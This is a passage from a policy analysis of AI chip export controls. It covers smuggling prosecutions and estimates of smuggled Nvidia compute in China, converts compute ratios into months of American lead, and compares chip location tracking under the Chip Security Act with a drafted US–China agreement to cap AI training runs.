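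A smuggler can throw away a tracker and keep the server. To evade location verification, the smuggler would have to keep the chips offline. The missing responses could raise an alarm but would not show where the chips had gone.

### Three prosecutions

The largest case by value concerns servers made by Super Micro. Prosecutors filed the indictment in New York on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are a co-founder of the company, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. All three are presumed innocent.

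The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The conspirators also allegedly deceived inspectors at a site where the company was supposed to be keeping its servers.

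Location verification would probably have raised an alarm, though only after the first servers had left for China. The chips should have begun replying to a server in Southeast Asia soon after delivery. If BIS had expected a first reply within three months, the missing replies could have exposed the scheme in 2024, before the company had placed most of its orders. But someone would have needed a list of the chips and a date by which each should reply.

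That person should also have been independent of the seller. Two of the defendants worked for the manufacturer, and prosecutors say they helped give its compliance staff false documents. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept a signed statement that every chip was accounted for, but that statement could have been false too.

The second case is harder to judge. In October the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China. If the company had bought the servers for use in California, neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's new rule would have required the servers to report, because the Act exempts chips inside the United States and Nvidia's rule covers only foreign cloud companies.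 If the company had declared an export to, say, Malaysia, the missing replies would have revealed the diversion.

CBS News found a similar gap in November. Some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Act would cover a chip after export, but a location check would not detect the leasing.

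In the third case, in August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure". At eight chips to a server, the case involves about 1,040 chips. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so Nvidia's location checks could have covered it. Those checks would have raised an alarm if the sellers had named a buyer outside China and Nvidia had expected the chips to report from the buyer's location. However, a manager with access to Nvidia's records might have been able to list the chips as returned or scrapped, which is another reason for someone outside the company to keep the register.

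### Estimating what nobody caught

Court cases reveal only detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) tries to estimate the rest. It first adds up the indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing.

Nearly 90 per cent of that total comes from two cases. The Super Micro indictment accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for another 111,000. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Location verification would suit this kind of dispute, since Megaspeed could settle much of it by showing where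 the missing chips are.

Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody detected. It guesses that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

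The share of smuggling that investigators have detected matters most and is the hardest number to check. If they have found 80 per cent of it, the true total is close to what they already allege. If they have found only 10 per cent, the total is several times higher.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, used that figure for 2024 and a similar model for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model. News of the Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, which shows how much these estimates depend on a few cases.

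Customs records offer a better cross-check because they don't depend on anyone catching a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to lie to customs than exporters in Malaysia. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, at the same value per unit of compute as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers could also appear in the indictments. The figure covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand but doesn't prove it.

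### China's compute by source

Smuggling is one of four ways Chinese companies get compute. ChinaTalk estimated all four in April 2026, using company filings for lawful purchases, shipment figures for Chinese chips, and known data centre projects for rented compute. Its ranges, like Epoch AI's, are meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Can location verification affect it? |
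|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Yes, for chips sold with the feature |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Yes, for chips sold with the feature |
| Lawful purchases, with or without a licence | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | No, unless a buyer resells them |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |
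| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | No |

ChinaTalk's total, including its own figure for smuggling, is about 2.8 million. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and got almost the same number. The author had not seen the first estimate, but acknowledged a lot of guesswork and noted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

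Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, combined with ChinaTalk's other figures, puts smuggled chips at 33 per cent of the compute inside China and 22 per cent once rented compute is included. The often-quoted claim that smuggled chips supply a third of China's compute leaves out rented chips. The smaller share is more relevant to the American lead, because a Chinese lab can train a model on a rented chip as well as on a smuggled one.

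Alibaba and ByteDance already train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips provide about 50 times the amount of compute that requires a licence under BIS's November 2026 rule.

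Rented compute is also the source that researchers know least about. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese customers could in theory be renting about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 after subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that leading American labs use. The deals journalists had reported added up to only about 670,000, and King thought the real number was probably near that. Cloud companies do not publish the figure, and as far as she knew, they did not give it to the American government either.

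The figure for Chinese-designed chips reflects a different failure of export controls. Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to get TSMC to make about 3 million dies for its Ascend chips, enough to match the computing power of about a million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's domestic total, so much of China's "domestic" compute probably comes from dies made in Taiwan. Location checks on Nvidia's chips could not have revealed this; TSMC would have had to find out who its customer was.

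These totals are from around the end of 2025 and are already out of date. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about as many as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese chip designers over several years. BIS's rule on remote access may reduce the amount of computing power rented, but the amount smuggled in 2026 is unknown.

### Huawei's 4 per cent and the 11-fold advantage

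Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even though it expects Huawei to nearly double its output. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are much more powerful and add up to 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's total. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also arrived at 4 per cent for 2026, using assumptions that favoured Huawei.

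Nvidia makes so much more compute than Huawei that smuggling even a small share of it would add a lot to China's supply. One per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 is 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of what Huawei will make. If 4 per cent reached China illegally, smugglers would supply slightly more compute than Huawei.

In the text of its paper, Anthropic doesn't name the study behind its figure of an 11-fold American advantage, but the figure matches the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimates how the chips made in 2026 would be divided. It assumes that American companies design chips with the computing power of 6.89 million B300s, that buyers in the United States get three-quarters of that computing power, and that China makes the equivalent of 167,000 B300s itself.

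If the United States banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, it would get 31 times as much new compute as China. If smugglers diverted 4 per cent of the American chips, China would gain about 276,000 units, more than doubling its supply, and the American advantage would fall to between 11.2 and 11.7 times.

If this study is Anthropic's source, Anthropic's 11-fold figure is the American advantage with smuggling still going on. Stopping the smuggling would then multiply that advantage by about 2.7. This effect is much larger than estimates of China's existing compute suggest, because the study counts only new chips and excludes rented ones.

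The 31-fold figure depends on how one measures a chip's performance. A second paper, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), estimated the advantage without exports or smuggling at 21-fold to 49-fold. The higher figure applies if American companies make full use of the Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with very short, four-bit numbers, which Hopper chips and the Huawei chips of the time lacked.

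The United States is not yet that far ahead in existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

### From compute to months

A ratio of compute can be turned into a length of time by asking how long China would need to reach the amount the United States has today. Suppose the United States has R times as much compute as China, and each country's compute grows g-fold a year. China will reach today's American level after t years, where gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

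lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g

If less smuggling multiplies the ratio by a factor r, the lead grows by:

extra lead in years = ln r ÷ ln g

For example, suppose less smuggling increases the American advantage by a quarter, so r is 1.25, and compute grows fourfold a year. The extra lead is then ln(1.25) ÷ ln(4), or 0.16 years, about two months.

This assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries, that equal compute produces equally good models, and that Chinese labs don't replace the smuggled chips with something else. It also treats each country's compute as one pool, as if a single lab could use all of it.

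Current estimates can replace both inputs. For g, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Labs also improve their methods, which lets the follower catch up sooner. Aschenbrenner's figures imply tenfold yearly growth when better methods are counted, which is a reasonable high value for g.

Based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ChinaTalk's other three figures, China has about 3.05 million H100-equivalents. If tracking had halved the smuggling, China would have 2.72 million, so r is 3.05 ÷ 2.72, or 1.12. The other rows below use the same method, except the last, which uses the Institute for Progress's scenarios.

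| Change in smuggling | r | Extra lead if g = 2.5 | Extra lead if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved, counting rented compute | 1.12 | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |
| Ended, counting rented compute | 1.28 | 3.2 months | 1.3 months |
| Ended, leaving out rented compute | 1.48 | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Ended, counting only chips made in 2026 | 2.7 | 13 months | 5.2 months |

The first row is the most realistic for a tracking system that smugglers can partly evade. Such a system would add between two and a half and six and a half weeks to the American lead, compared with the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Six and a half weeks is about as long as Anthropic's recent delay to its next model. The last row shows what could happen if China came to depend on smuggling for most of its new chips, but that result would require nearly perfect enforcement and no renting.

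The results depend heavily on how many chips were smuggled. With g at 2.5 and rented compute included, ending smuggling would add 1.5 months to the American lead if smugglers had brought in 290,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly seven months if they had brought in 1.6 million. All these results assume that the checks had been in place from the start. Chips already in China will stay there, so a system that begins in 2028 would take time to reach its full effect, and would reach it only if smuggling had kept its share of China's compute until then.

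### Why the result could be wrong

The calculation could be too low if smuggled chips go mainly to the best Chinese labs. Harithas made a similar argument for CSIS when he warned against judging the race by national totals. If a lab got half its compute from smuggled chips, losing them would halve its training compute, a setback of nine months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. All smuggled chips together provide about as much compute as xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025, which would be enough for a serious competitor if one company had them all.

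Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the capacity of Chinese chips, because it compares the chips' theoretical speed at arithmetic, and Nvidia's software keeps its chips busy more of the time. If a Huawei chip does only half the useful work that its specifications suggest, smuggled Nvidia chips make up a larger share of the computing power Chinese labs can use. A shortage of compute may also slow research into better methods, as Anthropic argues, and the formula leaves that out.

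Much of the smuggling is small-scale. Reporters for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal found dozens of sellers in 2024, many with only a few dozen chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Buyers ordering that many are probably running finished models or doing modest research, and taking away their chips would hardly delay the best Chinese model. There are also large traders, including one company that reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in about three months of 2025, but nobody has published a reliable account of where most of the chips ended up.

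The most serious reason to expect a smaller effect is probably that a lab that could no longer buy smuggled B200s could rent them in Malaysia. It would also get help from the data centre's engineers, whereas Nvidia does not service smuggled chips. If Chinese labs replaced half of the lost compute by renting, ending smuggling would add about 1.5 months to the American lead instead of 3.2, assuming 2.5-fold growth. The November 2026 rule on remote access should make renting harder, so stopping smuggling and restricting remote access each matter more if the other works. Chinese labs can also stay close through distillation, which needs less compute.

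For these reasons, the figures in months are best read as indicating scale. Tracking probably changes the lead by weeks or a few months, unless smuggled chips are concentrated in one or two leading labs.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

Tracking can only be as useful as the controls it enforces, and Chinese researchers complain of too little compute. In Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, a writer who visited several of China's leading AI companies in 2026 describes becoming convinced that the shortage was holding them back. The article cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

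DeepSeek is the clearest example of a delay. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware. DeepSeek's earlier success is weaker evidence against the controls than it may seem, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, started collecting chips long before the controls began. High-Flyer had 1,000 chips by 2019 and later became one of five Chinese companies with a very large stock, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

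Chinese labs are also short of money. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan blamed their lack of compute on both export controls and limited capital, and said that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these would leave the Americans with 6.4 times as much new compute, with the higher price accounting for a factor of 1.6 and the lower spending for a factor of four. The formula above turns the factor of 1.6 into about six months of lead at 2.5-fold growth, or two and a half months at tenfold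 growth.

This split probably understates the effect of the controls, which may also cause part of the gap in spending. Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy as many of the best chips as they wanted. Even so, it would be a mistake to credit the controls with the whole American lead, or to expect China to catch up at once if they ended.

### Have they sped up Chinese chip making?

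There is good evidence that the controls have helped Huawei find customers. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei also overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China after Washington restricted the H20. Beijing's own import limits have since helped Huawei find customers too.

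Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is expanding too. The Institute for Progress cites a forecast that SMIC would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Chinese engineers have also learned to get more out of the chips they have, for instance by processing many users' requests together and splitting the work of answering them between different machines.

But Huawei cannot make many more finished chips while memory is scarce, even with more customers and more dies. The revenue forecast also overstates the growth in Huawei's output if prices are rising, as they did for its newest chip in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028 would raise that share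 to only 11 per cent. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The memory shortage will ease, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The weakness of each Huawei chip will then start to matter more. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing process, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier, made with a much better process.

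So far, there is stronger evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese labs than that they have helped China make chips it would not otherwise have made. Ding's warning in ChinAI about an independent Chinese industry applies mostly to the 2030s.

A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while the restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many of those customers it can supply. Location verification helps enforce only the ban on chips. It would send more buyers to Huawei by taking smuggled Nvidia chips off the Chinese market, but as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, those buyers would raise its prices more than its output.

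## Tracking to keep a lead and tracking to cap capability

The same record of where AI chips are could help a government keep a lead over a rival or enforce a cap on everyone's AI capabilities, including its own. The Chip Security Act would serve only the first purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement between the United States and China to serve the second, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that building one too early could cause human extinction.

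### What a cap adds to location tracking

Under the draft, the two countries would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules would apply equally to American and Chinese chips. Every member would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at a site it had declared to the coalition.

Training runs could use at most 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors inside the building. Both governments would receive all the coalition's data, and either could request an inspection of a suspicious site in the other's territory.

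Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to it. The table compares the plan with Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act.

| | Keeping a lead: Chip Security Act | Capping capability: draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported AI chips, but none inside the United States | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in any member country |
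| Checks on use | None | Continuous |
| Trigger for action | Illegal diversion to China or another listed country | An oversized or unapproved training run, or an undeclared cluster |
| Access to the data | Whoever runs the check, and the Commerce Department if it asks | Both governments |
| Limits on the enforcing state | None | The same as for everyone else |

The figure of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the coalition could mostly leave smaller sets alone. But it might struggle to find every cluster it was supposed to watch. Scher and colleagues expect that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

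Checking what chips are doing is harder than finding them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the two as separate problems. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. To show that a data centre was not training a large model, they would have to account for most of its chips' working hours, for instance by rerunning a sample of the jobs it had declared. A government determined to cheat could also split one training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

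Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is one promising remedy. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only short pieces of text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a finished model, but it would be of little use in a large training run.

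The draft's mutual checks have a gap because inspecting a suspected secret site would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. A refusal would look suspicious, but each government would still depend heavily on its own satellites and spies to find what the other had hidden.

### One cluster in Texas and Shenzhen

Suppose a company in Texas starts a three-month training run on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster would pass 10²² operations in under two minutes and 10²⁴ in less than three hours. By the end, the run would be more than 750 times the size the draft allows.

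The Chip Security Act would not trigger any response to the run, because Commerce would have no location data from the cluster and no reason under the Act to ask what the chips were being used for. An official responsible for preserving the American lead would probably welcome the run.

Under the draft agreement, the coalition would already be monitoring the cluster. The company would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's size in advance, and inspectors would refuse the run because of its size alone, unless the coalition had made an exception. If the company went ahead anyway, the inspectors would have less than three hours to notice and stop the run before it crossed the limit.

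If the American government refused to stop the run, China could file a complaint. The United States would then have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, by which time the run could be more than 40 times the permitted size. The limit includes a safety margin, so this might not be a disaster, but the agreement would work much better if inspectors prevented the run from starting. The draft would let China sabotage or even bomb the cluster as a last resort, and the United States would already have promised not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

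If the same 100,000 chips were in Shenzhen, BIS would treat their presence there as a violation unless somebody had a licence to send them. It would not matter whether they were training the world's most powerful model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle.

Whether a location check would reveal the cluster depends on how the chips got there. If an exporter had declared them as bound for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would almost certainly notice 100,000 missing replies. If smugglers had taken them straight from Texas, no one would be expecting replies from them, and BIS would have to learn about the move from satellite images or an informant. It could then punish the sellers and try to cut off the buyer's supply, but it could not enter the building or stop the training run.

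The draft agreement would apply the same rules in Shenzhen as in Texas. The coalition would need 14 days' notice before the chips moved, and would normally approve the move because both countries would be members. The owner could then run existing models on the chips indefinitely, under inspection, but could not use them for the three-month training run. If China hid the cluster, that would itself be a violation. The United States could respond with sanctions and, if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project, sabotage.

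If the Shenzhen cluster used only Huawei chips, American location checks would not detect it, but the draft agreement would count those chips like any others.

### Could export tracking prepare for a cap?

People who want to cap AI capability have good reasons to welcome export tracking. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test methods that a broader AI agreement may need later, and that these methods would be useful in the meantime. A timed signal from Singapore works the same way whether it is used to find smugglers or to enforce a treaty. The private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit could also gain experience inspecting data centres.

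Some of their proposals go beyond location. One is to audit how much compute a cloud company supplies to each customer by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The result is a total number of operations, which is also how the draft agreement measures a training run. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives BIS some reason to develop such audits.

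Good records may be even more valuable than tracking technology. Scher and colleagues rate sales records from the previous few years as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more. They rate location firmware as only somewhat useful, and only for small clusters, partly because owners can decline to install it. They also hope engineers will eventually develop secure ways to monitor chips remotely. Adding these to existing chips might then take one to two years if somebody was already tracking the chips, while producing new chips with built-in monitoring might take four years.

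Stopping smuggling now would also leave fewer chips for inspectors to find later. Hidden chips remain a danger even when new production far exceeds them, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips regardless of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China. Even 100,000 would be enough to build the Texas cluster if one owner had them all. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep large amounts of compute in fewer countries, so an agreement would need the cooperation of fewer governments.

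But a cap has to reassure two governments that distrust each other, and a tracking system run by one of them reassures only that one. Even if BIS gave China its entire register, China could not rule out a secret project in Texas with it. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. CSET's proposed independent server operator would not solve this problem, because BIS would certify it.

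An American export register would also omit most of the chips that matter. By Epoch AI's figures, even a perfect record of every chip outside the United States and China would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. The projects a cap aims to stop would most likely run on chips in those two countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that China will track its own chips, but if each government kept its register private, neither would know what the other had.

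Tracking could also encourage China to make chips that nobody else can track. A Chinese buyer who dislikes reporting to an American company has one more reason to choose Huawei, and the Chip Security Act already includes a waiver in case many foreign chips lack location checks. Untrackable Chinese chips would be worse for a cap than for the American lead. The draft agreement would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory, and would halt production wherever they could not. That is easier while TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. If China built a large industry of its own, it would have to admit foreign inspectors to its factories, and it would be better placed to leave the agreement and resume making chips. But tracking is probably a minor cause, because export controls give China a much stronger reason to build its own industry.

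The equipment and records from export tracking would therefore help inspectors enforce a cap, but they would do little to persuade China to accept one. The United States could prepare for a cap more directly by registering large clusters at home, as it began to do in 2023, or by letting Chinese engineers examine the location firmware for hidden functions. Neither step would help BIS much in catching smugglers, so officials concerned only with export controls have little reason to take them.

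An American lead could also allow a cap without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that strong export controls and very good security for model weights might keep other countries far enough behind for the United States to restrict its own companies by domestic law without fear that others would overtake them, at least in the short term. This would fit Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty would be unstable. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Better tracking could add weeks or a few months, but they think a pause might need to last decades.

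### Where the agreement between supporters ends

FDD Action (2026) supports the Chip Security Act because it believes the United States is "in a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". Scher and colleagues want to end that race, but the steps they recommend taking now also include tracking AI chips, along with setting up an American interagency group to develop location verification. They want to keep advanced chip making in a few countries, and the agreement they propose would deny chips to countries that refused to join.

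Both groups can support the same rule because a missing chip is a problem for both. FDD Action fears that the chip will strengthen a rival, while Scher and colleagues fear that it will end up in a project no inspector can find. They can support the bill without agreeing on what American companies may do with chips that are where they should be.

That agreement would probably end over a proposal to extend the register to chips in the United States and share it with China. Supporters who want to win the race would gain nothing from a limit on American training runs. They would also worry that a list of American clusters would show China what to attack. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips at known sites partly because the chips would be easier to attack there, and a country that might lose its clusters if it cheated would be less likely to cheat.

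Disagreements could arise sooner over chip design. The Act's supporters promise that chips will keep working after a failed location check. The draft agreement would allow remote switches that the United States and China could jointly use to disable chips if they could not verify what the chips were doing. Engineers working only to the Act's requirements would have no reason to include such a switch.

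The supporters could also disagree about a lawful sale of 100,000 advanced chips to a company in Shenzhen. Someone who wants to preserve the American lead might oppose the sale even if every chip stayed where the licence required. Under the draft agreement, the coalition would normally approve the sale if inspectors could monitor how the company used the chips.
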